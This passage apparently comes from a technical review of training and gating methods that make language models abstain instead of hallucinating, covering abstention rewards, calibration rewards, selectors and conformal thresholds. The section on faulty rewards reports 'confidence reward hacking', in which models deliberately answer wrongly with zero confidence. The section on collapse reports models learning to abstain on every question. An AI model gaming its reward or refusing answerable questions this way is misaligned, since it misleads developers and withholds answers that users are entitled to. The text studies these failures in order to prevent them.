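Reinforcement learning needs no list of questions to decline, only a checker that scores the model's responses. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention $r$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)$ on average, or $2p - 1$, and this exceeds $r$ when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

A reward of $r = 0$ therefore sets a threshold of 0.5, the same as a penalty of $L = 1$. A reward of 0.5 sets it at 0.75, the same as $L = 3$. In the equivalent scheme that gives a reward of $c$ for abstaining and 0 for an error, the threshold is $c$.

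Most experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a group consists of one false answer and one abstention, and the reward is −1 for anything that isn't right, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. With $r = 0$ for abstaining, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the false answer −1. If the other response is a right answer instead, it has an advantage of +1 and the abstention −1, so the model learns to answer.

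This kind of training can also reduce confident errors, provided that the model ever abstains on them. Eight samples for CONFIDENTLY WRONG would nearly all give the same false answer and lose one point each, so a single abstention among them would stand out for its higher score.

TruthRL uses $r = 0$. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieved documents, including two versions with other rewards.

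| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RL, no credit for abstaining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| RL, $r = -0.5$ | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| RL, $r = 0$ (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| RL, $r = 0.5$ | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

TruthRL more than halved the errors and gave more right answers than prompting did. The gain in right answers depends partly on the documents. Without documents, Llama's average error rate across the four benchmarks fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, and its share of right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. For Qwen2.5 7B, errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

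Wei and colleagues conclude that $r = 0$ gives the best balance, but they judge this by right answers minus wrong ones, which is utility at $L = 1$. At $L = 3$, $r = 0.5$ has the higher utility, 0.03 against −0.02. A developer should therefore choose $r$ based on how much harm an error does rather than default to zero.

The model also seems to have learned to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. On questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained without credit for abstaining was wrong on nearly all of them. On GSM8K it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right. Wei and colleagues found far fewer errors among its confident responses than before training, even though training had raised its overall confidence. They also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the 256-sample test had labeled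 as unknown. That raised the error rate on CRAG from 19.4% to 21.9%, probably because the labels stayed fixed while the model kept learning.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied $r$ on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added an "I don't know" option to the questions. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

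| $r$ | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Abstentions rise with $r$ in both models, and much faster in the smaller one. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but this trend is far larger than that. At $r = 0.3$, Qwen3 4B gave 17 fewer wrong answers and 17 fewer right answers per hundred questions. Its utility is therefore unchanged at $L = 1$, but rises from −0.17 to 0.17 at $L = 3$.

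### Collapse into always abstaining

Granite's 100% abstention at $r = 0.3$ is partly reasonable given the reward. Abstaining on everything earns 0.30 per question, while the version trained at $r = 0$ would earn 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78, or 0.32, under the same reward. A model this weak therefore loses very little reward by never answering.

Collapse is a bigger problem when the model could have learned to do much better. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show this with a small network that can either try to solve a maze or retreat to an easily reached safe square. Every maze has a solution. Solving one earns 1, retreating earns $c$ and failing earns 0. At $c = 0.4$, the network retreated every time after a few training steps, both with GRPO and with a similar algorithm called RLOO. With RLOO, this happened at every value of $c$ from 0.3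 up. At 0.2 the network learned a little and then stalled, and at 0.1 it stopped retreating. An entropy bonus did not help. A language model, Qwen3 1.7B, also abstained on every training problem after RLOO training on mathematics problems at $c = 0.4$.

Early in training, the model solves few problems, so abstaining earns more reward than trying. The model then abstains more often and has fewer attempts to learn from. Once it abstains 99% of the time, a group of eight samples has a 92% chance of consisting entirely of abstentions. All eight then earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Arora and colleagues prove that the average gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability of outcomes other than abstaining.

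A model that never abstains gets stuck in the same way. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. Jha and colleagues set the reward for abstaining to $r = -0.25$, but there were almost no abstentions to reward, so the rate stayed near zero. Errors still fell from 54% to 34% because the model got better at mathematics.

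They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to say "I don't know" before RL. When they relabeled a random 30% of the answers this way and followed with RL at $r = -0.5$, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Relabeling the questions the model had got wrong, as R-Tuning does, worked less well, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues think this is because R-Tuning produced too many abstentions. It left the model saying "I don't know" about 60% of the time before RL began, and the model never recovered.

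Arora and colleagues change the objective instead. Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with logarithms:

$$J = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1 - p_E)$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability of solving a problem and $p_E$ that of an error. The logarithm of $p_S$ drops without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so the incentive to solve problems persists. Suppose a model abstains with probability 0.990, errs with 0.006 and succeeds with 0.004, and $c$ is 0.4. A small increase in the logit for success improves the average reward at a rate of 0.0024 and $J$ at a rate of 0.60, which is 250 times as steep. A group made up entirely of abstentions still provides no training signal under this method, but a rare success counts for much more when it occurs.

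GracefulRL also trains a single model for several levels of caution. During training, each problem comes with one of five phrases, ranging from "always attempt an answer" ($c = 0$) to "be quite careful and avoid guessing" ($c = 0.8$). On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Qwen3 4B answered 79.1% of problems wrongly at $c = 0$ and 8.9% at $c = 0.8$, while its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

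These figures imply that the cautious setting left at least 73% of the problems unanswered and that at least a third of its answers were wrong. Fewer than a fifth would be wrong if the model answered only when its chance of being right exceeded 0.8. GracefulRL's objective may explain some of this, because it has the right threshold but doesn't make the model always abstain below it. For a problem on which an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, $J$ is highest if the model always tries when $p \ge c$ and otherwise tries with probability $(1-c)/(1-p)$. At $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.7$, such a model would answer UNSURE only a third of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would always abstain.

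The phrases kept some of their effect outside mathematics. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions from history, medicine and other fields, the F1 score for abstaining on the right questions (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.47 at $c = 0.2$ to 0.68 at $c = 0.8$. An ordinary chat version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.59.

A model can learn to be more cautious without succeeding less often. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, giving it half a point for stopping safely. It won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained only to win. They guess that avoiding risky moves keeps the board in a state from which it is easier to win.

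### Paying for an accurate probability

A reward for abstaining builds the threshold into the model, or a few thresholds if training is conditioned on them. A stated probability leaves the choice to whoever uses the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and then a confidence $q$, and pay it for correctness minus the squared error of the confidence. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

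$$p\,[1 - (1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Expected reward is highest when $q = p$, because any other report subtracts $(q-p)^2$. It then equals $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model still gets more reward for finding a better answer. For UNSURE, reporting 0.40 gives an average reward of 0.16, while reporting certainty gives −0.20. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gives exactly 0, which is less than the 0.16 for trying and reporting 0.40.

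Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs from the supplied material, so some questions had no good basis for an answer. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Six others: right | ECE | AUROC |
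|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR changed the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA but hardly changed the number of errors, since the model still answers every question. Reducing wrong answers requires a confidence cutoff, and how well a cutoff works depends mainly on AUROC. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is only moderate. The average token probabilities of answers from the model trained only on correctness ranked those answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, though their ECE was 0.36. On the mathematics tests, a separate classifier trained to predict errors reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. Outside its training data, RLCR also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted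 one another.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same reward in a different way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first tried the open-rubric idea of Kalai and colleagues, giving the model a random threshold $t$ in each training prompt and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. But Qwen3 4B abstained at about the same rate whatever the threshold, and too often even at $t = 0$. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The penalty may also contribute, since it reaches 99 points at $t = 0.99$. GracefulRL, which did make a model respond to stated levels of caution, uses five fixed levels and no such penalty.

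They then took the threshold out of the prompt and averaged over it. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t - 1$, which sets the threshold at exactly $t$. The model states a confidence $q$, and a program releases the answer whenever $q \ge t$. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average reward is

$$\text{right: } q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2 \qquad \text{wrong: } -q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -q^2$$

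These are the rewards of RLCR. Paying for an accurate probability therefore amounts to paying for good abstention at every threshold at once.

After this training on mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B got 39.5% right on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, compared with 36.1% for the same model trained on correctness alone. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.79. With a confidence cutoff of 0.5, the program would have released a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 78% of problems, against 39%. GPT-5 got 68.0% right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

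The skill partly transferred to factual questions. On SimpleQA, where the small model answered only 5.8% of questions correctly, training on mathematics raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 and lowered a smoothed version of ECE from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still very poor. Wu and colleagues point out that this is about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45, but GPT-5 scored 0.10.

Arora and colleagues compared their conditioned model, GracefulRL, with RLCR plus a cutoff on mathematics problems. GracefulRL gave more correct answers at the same error rate, at both model sizes they tried. This suggests that training a model directly to decide whether to answer can work better than training it to state a probability and applying a cutoff afterwards, at least in the subject it was trained on.

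### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the RLCR formula can reward deliberately wrong answers. If the squared error counts double, a model that reports its true chance of being right, $p$, gets an expected reward of $p - 2p(1-p)$, or $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. The model then does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which gets a reward of zero. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, this happens whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. If the reward covers calibration alone, a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence scores as well as a surely right one given with full confidence, and is far easier to produce.

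Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They work out which rewards rule it out. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(q)$ that for a wrong one. The model has no reason to fail on purpose or misstate its confidence if

$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q} \le 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

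For RLCR, both fractions equal −2 and $f(0) = g(0) = 0$. Doubling the squared error keeps the fractions equal but lowers $f(0)$ to −1 while $g(0)$ stays at 0, so a right answer given with zero confidence earns less than a wrong answer given with zero confidence.

To see whether models exploit this, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on several datasets. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the shares of right answers were:

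| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative loss is greatest on hard questions, as the formulas predict. On the mathematics set DeepMath, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, and some models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On an easier mathematics set, however, doubling the squared error did almost no harm, so a model doesn't always learn to exploit a faulty reward.

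Calibrated abstention at a threshold of 0.5 would require the model to write "Unknown" whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Here that behavior is a failure because the developers wanted the model to answer and state low confidence, and because it also gave fewer correct answers to easy questions.

Some of the sound rewards punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models mostly shifted in the direction that the reward favored, so developers can choose a reward that discourages confident errors. However, the most cautious reward cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easier DeepMath problems, though it left accuracy nearly unchanged on the other three datasets.

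### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

The RLCR derivation shows that accuracy and calibration are compatible once training has found the best policy, but not that each training step can improve both. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals conflict during training. Under ordinary GRPO, Qwen3 8B's average confidence, measured by the probability of its generated text, rose from 0.88 to over 0.98. They consider an overconfident model that still gives its right responses more confidence than its wrong ones. Making the right responses more probable raises the model's average confidence, but calibration requires it to fall, so the gradients for the two goals point in opposing directions.

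However, the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it computes the calibration gradient. Model B, for example, gave its six right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its four wrong ones 0.95. If it learns to answer a seventh question correctly, its average confidence rises from 0.974 to 0.978, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.374 to 0.278. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of a real conflict than the experiments are.

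The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), splits each response into two blocks. The first holds the reasoning and the answer, and the second holds the stated confidence. Correctness alone determines the update to the first block. The second earns

$$-\left|\,q - \big(\lambda \bar{R} + (1-\lambda) R\big)\right|$$

where $R$ is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong, $\bar{R}$ is the share of right responses in the group, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The group's share is a steadier target than a single outcome: with eight responses, its variance is an eighth as large.

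Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the results for Qwen3 8B were:

| | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no stated confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 (from token probabilities) |
| GRPO, with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

RLCR is 3.9 points less accurate than plain GRPO, but only 0.9 points less accurate than GRPO when that model also has to state its confidence. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from the response format. Damani and colleagues found a loss of 0.2 points on mathematics with an older model. The gap was larger on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, where RLCR solved 26.7%, GRPO 32.0% and DCPO 31.4%. The last row of the table is the best evidence for keeping the updates separate, since merging them lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration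 error.

As Tan and colleagues note, DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, under which reporting the true probability is always best. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 40% of a group's responses are right. The target is then 0.7 for the right responses and 0.2 for the wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart does best by always reporting 0.2, the more common target. If 60% were right, it would do best by reporting 0.8. If the reward used squared error instead of absolute error, the best reports would be the true rates, 0.4 and 0.6, and the updates could stay just as separate.

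## Deciding from outside whether an answer is released

A developer can also make a system abstain without retraining the model, by checking each answer before the user sees it. A scorer estimates the probability that the answer is right, and a program releases the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold $t$ and otherwise shows "I don't know". The developer can make the system more cautious just by raising $t$, but the check can only be as good as the scorer's estimates.

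### From P(True) to a trained selector

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the measure and found that a model judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of its own samples.

P(True) is often too high, and a developer can correct it with questions whose answers are known. Let $z$ be the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Logistic recalibration replaces the raw score with

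$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

and picks the $a$ and $b$ that best fit the labeled answers. Suppose answers with a gap of $z = 2$ are right only 62% of the time. Their raw P(True) is 0.88, but $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$ bring it down to 0.62.

Recalibration with a positive $a$ keeps the answers in the same order, so a false answer that ranked above true ones still does. Changing the order requires a different score.

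A selector is a scorer trained for this purpose. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, answer 2,000 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA, once greedily and three times by sampling. They marked the 8,000 answers as right or wrong against lists of accepted answers. They trained a small set of added weights to predict those marks from the question and answer alone, again using the logits of "True" and "False", and then recalibrated the new score on 500 other questions.

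### The selector against reinforcement learning

Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself, which makes their October 2026 study a rare comparison of the two approaches. The reward is $1 - t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the utility defined earlier multiplied by $1 - t$, so answering still has a positive expected reward exactly when $p > t$.

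They trained four reinforcement learning (RL) variants with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompts. The variants differ in how many responses the algorithm compares at a time, whether each question appears with one threshold or all three, and whether the penalty follows the stated threshold or stays fixed at 0.75. The tests used two thresholds that were not in the training prompts, 0.65 and 0.85, with 2,000 new questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The table averages utility and coverage over both thresholds and, for trained systems, over three training runs with different random seeds. Selective risk is calculated from all the released answers pooled together.

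| | TriviaQA: utility | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: utility | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| RL, groups of 4, one threshold | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| RL, groups of 8, one threshold | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| RL, groups of 8, three thresholds | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
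| The same with a fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Raw P(True) | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | | 0 | 0% | |

On TriviaQA, averaged across thresholds, the selector released more answers than recalibrated P(True), and fewer of them were wrong. At a threshold of 0.65, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate on the questions it answered was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for recalibrated P(True). At 0.85, recalibrated P(True) released two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong.

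The selector improved utility because it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78 for P(True). When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to rescale P(True), utility didn't improve. The selector's utility was 0.018 higher than that of recalibrated P(True), with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026, and it was higher with every seed.

The RL variants showed no consistent gain. The expected variant did better on average in all three planned comparisons between them, but every interval included zero and every difference changed sign with the seed. One difficulty with the reward is that the model learns about the penalty only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. If all the responses in a group are answers, raising $t$ lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels the change.

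This doesn't show that selectors beat RL in general. The selector trained on more questions than each RL run did (2,000 versus 504), although it took less time (about 40 minutes versus about two hours). TruthRL cut errors sharply with RL, using different data and a different grader.

On NQ-Open, the selector did better than recalibrated P(True) but worse than always abstaining. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities were too high. If they had been well calibrated, fewer than 35% of the answers released at a threshold of 0.65 would have been wrong, and fewer than 15% at 0.85, but the actual figures were 45.7% and 33.8%. Terven and colleagues had fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA, and a given score evidently meant a lower chance of being right on NQ-Open. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar failure when moving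 recalibrated P(True) from TriviaQA to PopQA, where it did worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75.

Strict grading explains part of the shortfall. In a review of 150 responses, Terven and colleagues found 40 that were correct but didn't match an accepted answer. Correcting the grades of the reviewed responses raised the selector's utility on NQ-Open to −0.004 and left its advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged.

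### Setting the threshold from a calibration set

Conformal methods give a guarantee, whereas recalibration gives an estimate with no limit on how wrong it can be. The score used in conformal methods doesn't have to be a probability, because it serves only to rank answers. The cutoff is chosen using a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, count a loss of 1 when the system releases a wrong answer and 0 when it releases a right one or abstains. Suppose that, at some threshold, the system releases $k$ wrong answers to the $n$ calibration questions. Their rule takes the lowest threshold at which

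$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of wrong releases that the developer will accept. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next question going wrong. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely to cause an error than any of them, so the chance of releasing a wrong answer to it is at most $\alpha$. This holds on average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that does worse.

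With a better score, the system can meet the same guarantee while abstaining less often. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on questions that often have long answers, using 3,200 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.10$. The system abstained on 22% of questions when it ranked answers by their probability and on 12% when it ranked them by agreement among samples. Both times it released a wrong answer to about 8% of questions.

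A limit on the chance of releasing a wrong answer does not ensure that the released answers are reliable. That chance equals coverage times selective risk, so a system can meet the limit by answering few questions. For example, a system that answers 20% of questions meets a target of $\alpha = 0.10$ even if half of its released answers are wrong, because it releases a wrong answer to only 10% of all questions.

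Limiting selective risk itself is harder. The conformal proof relies on the fact that lowering the threshold never reduces the number of wrong releases. But lowering the threshold can raise or lower selective risk, as the three example questions showed. Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that the standard guarantee therefore doesn't carry over. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an exact case in which an earlier method, LEC, exceeds its error target for this reason.

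The CIC method avoids the problem by checking each threshold separately. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix $K$ candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, they count the $m$ answers the system would release on the calibration set and the $k$ wrong ones among them, then compute an upper bound on the true error rate. They choose the lowest threshold whose bound is at most $\alpha$. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

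They try two bounds. The Hoeffding bound adds a margin to the observed error rate:

$$\frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which *COIN* (2025) had already used for this purpose, is the error rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only $\delta/K$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} p^i (1-p)^{m-i} = \frac{\delta}{K}$$

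Take a calibration set of 199 questions, a target of 10% and two candidate thresholds, with $\delta = 0.10$. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | $(k+1)/(n+1)$ | Observed selective risk | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 15 | 8.0% | 12.5% | 18.6% | 23.7% |

Conformal abstention sets the threshold at 0.7 because 8% is below the target, even though one in eight released answers is wrong. CIC sets it at 0.9 with the Clopper–Pearson bound but returns no threshold with the Hoeffding bound, because 60 answers are too few. Even with no errors, the Hoeffding bound would require 150 released answers to certify an error rate of at most 10% here, while Clopper–Pearson would require 29.

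The choice between the Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds also matters with real models. Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models, using semantic entropy as the score and repeating each test on 100 random splits of the data. Qwen2.5 3B got 16.3% of TriviaQA questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 10%, it answered 52% of questions under Clopper–Pearson and got 8.6% of those wrong. Under Hoeffding, it answered 38% and got 6.4% of those wrong.

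Lin and Dong accept a weaker guarantee so that their method can answer more questions. The guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, but at a target of 15% the method answered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the questions than one using a Hoeffding bound.

CIC guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it either returns no threshold or returns one whose selective risk is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee doesn't apply to individual answers, and a threshold that passes isn't necessarily safe. When thresholds rarely pass, those that do often pass by luck. With a target of 5%, Vicuna 13B, an older open model, got a threshold on CommonsenseQA in only 14 of the 100 splits, and in those 14 an average of 5.5% of the released answers were wrong.

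The experiments also use a looser test than the theorem, checking every score observed in the calibration set against $\delta$ instead of $\delta/K$ and keeping the loosest threshold that passes. The average error rate still stayed below the target in all but two of the combinations that returned a threshold, and those two rarely returned one.

If no threshold meets the target error rate, the model may be making too many confident errors. Vicuna 7B answered 41% of CommonsenseQA questions wrongly, and no threshold ever qualified for a 5% target on that test. Either its most confident answers contained too many errors, or too few answers were confident enough to certify a threshold. The calibration set can thus reveal that confident errors are too common, but it can't identify which new answers are confident errors.

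### When new questions differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees require exchangeability, which means the new question is as likely as any calibration question to appear at any place in the combined list. If a developer calibrates on quiz questions and users ask about medicine, the assumption fails, and so does the reasoning behind the extra 1.

Even a change in the mix of familiar questions can push selective risk above the limit. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, 5% of released answers to easy questions and 25% of released answers to hard questions are wrong. If 80% of released answers are to easy questions, selective risk is 9%. If that share falls to 40%, selective risk rises to 17%, although the model, score and threshold have not changed.

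In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of questions. They then set separate thresholds for groups of questions, arranged by subject and difficulty. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of their three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B abstained on every question. The method also requires the developer to know the relevant groups in advance and to have enough calibration questions for each.

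The guarantee also depends on how answers are graded. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as right if its wording is sufficiently similar to the reference answer, so their limit applies to what that measure counts as an error. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked a standard word-overlap score by hand on 100 long answers and found that it had misjudged 45.

### An instruction and a gate with different failures

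A developer can also instruct the model to abstain when it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such an instruction, an outside gate, and the two combined. An earlier version, *Hallucination as Misclassification*, appeared at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR.

The gate averages three numbers between 0 and 1: agreement among three sampled answers ($A$), similarity between the answers to the original and a reworded question ($P$), and the share of the answer's words that occur in the supplied text ($C$). It blocks the answer when

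$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten for each of five situations, and tested three older OpenAI models. These are the counts out of ten for GPT-4o mini in four of the situations:

| | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right answers | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Two sources disagree: hallucinations | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Related text without the answer: hallucinations | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
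| Prompt demands a confident answer: hallucinations | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gate never blocked an answerable question, but it let through seven of the ten answers based on conflicting sources. The model had picked one source and kept to it, so its answers agreed with one another, stayed stable under rewording and shared words with the text. Even at the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26), $S$ is only 0.54, just below the cutoff. Wen and colleagues note more generally that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a question can be answered.

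With the instruction, the model caught the conflicts but also declined a question it could answer. Combining the instruction with the gate keeps that fault, because the system abstains whenever either one triggers it. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the combination scored the same as the instruction alone. It helped only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which follows instructions less reliably, preventing one hallucination in 50 questions.

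In a second test, of 100 questions with no supplied text, Hintsanen counted every abstention as correct, even if the model could have answered correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 questions under the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. The gate looked more useful here than in the first test, but a gate that blocked every answer would also have scored 100. Without any text, $C$ is zero, which makes blocking more likely. The combined system needs about 22 calls to the model per question.

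With only ten questions per situation, the exact rates mean little. The failure on conflicting sources is more informative because it happens for a clear reason: the gate relies on agreement, which recurring errors also produce.

### An outside threshold or a trained policy

An outside threshold is easy to adjust. If the answers and scores stay fixed, raising $t$ can only remove answers. In the study by Terven and colleagues, raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the selector's coverage of TriviaQA from about 41% to 21%. Stating the same change in the prompt lowered coverage by only 2.0 percentage points in the RL variant trained on all three thresholds and by 2.2 points in the variant with a fixed penalty. Tying the reward to the stated threshold therefore seems to have added no control.

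Decisions made outside the model are also easier to audit. A developer who stores the answers and scores can work out which answers a different threshold would have released, and which of those were wrong. If the model is instead trained to decide when to abstain, changing the threshold requires running it again, and its answers may change.

An outside check is only as reliable as its score and can't improve the answers. It also adds a scoring step to each question, and sometimes many extra samples. A trained policy decides whether to answer as it generates, so it needs no extra computation per question. Training can also improve the answers, as it did for TruthRL with documents to consult. Some trained policies can be steered too. GracefulRL responded to stated levels of caution and still did better than RLCR with a cutoff.

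The selector is so far the better-supported choice for a developer who expects to change the threshold often and can label a few hundred typical questions. However, the evidence comes mainly from one 14-billion-parameter model answering quiz questions, and on NQ-Open, releasing no answers would have worked better than using the selector.

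## Testing whether a model abstains at the right times

*Know2Guess* showed that a model can abstain often without abstaining on the right questions. A useful test therefore also checks whether the model abstains more when errors carry a larger penalty, and whether the questions it declines are ones it would have got wrong, since a model can pass one of these checks and fail the other.

### Stating the penalty in the question

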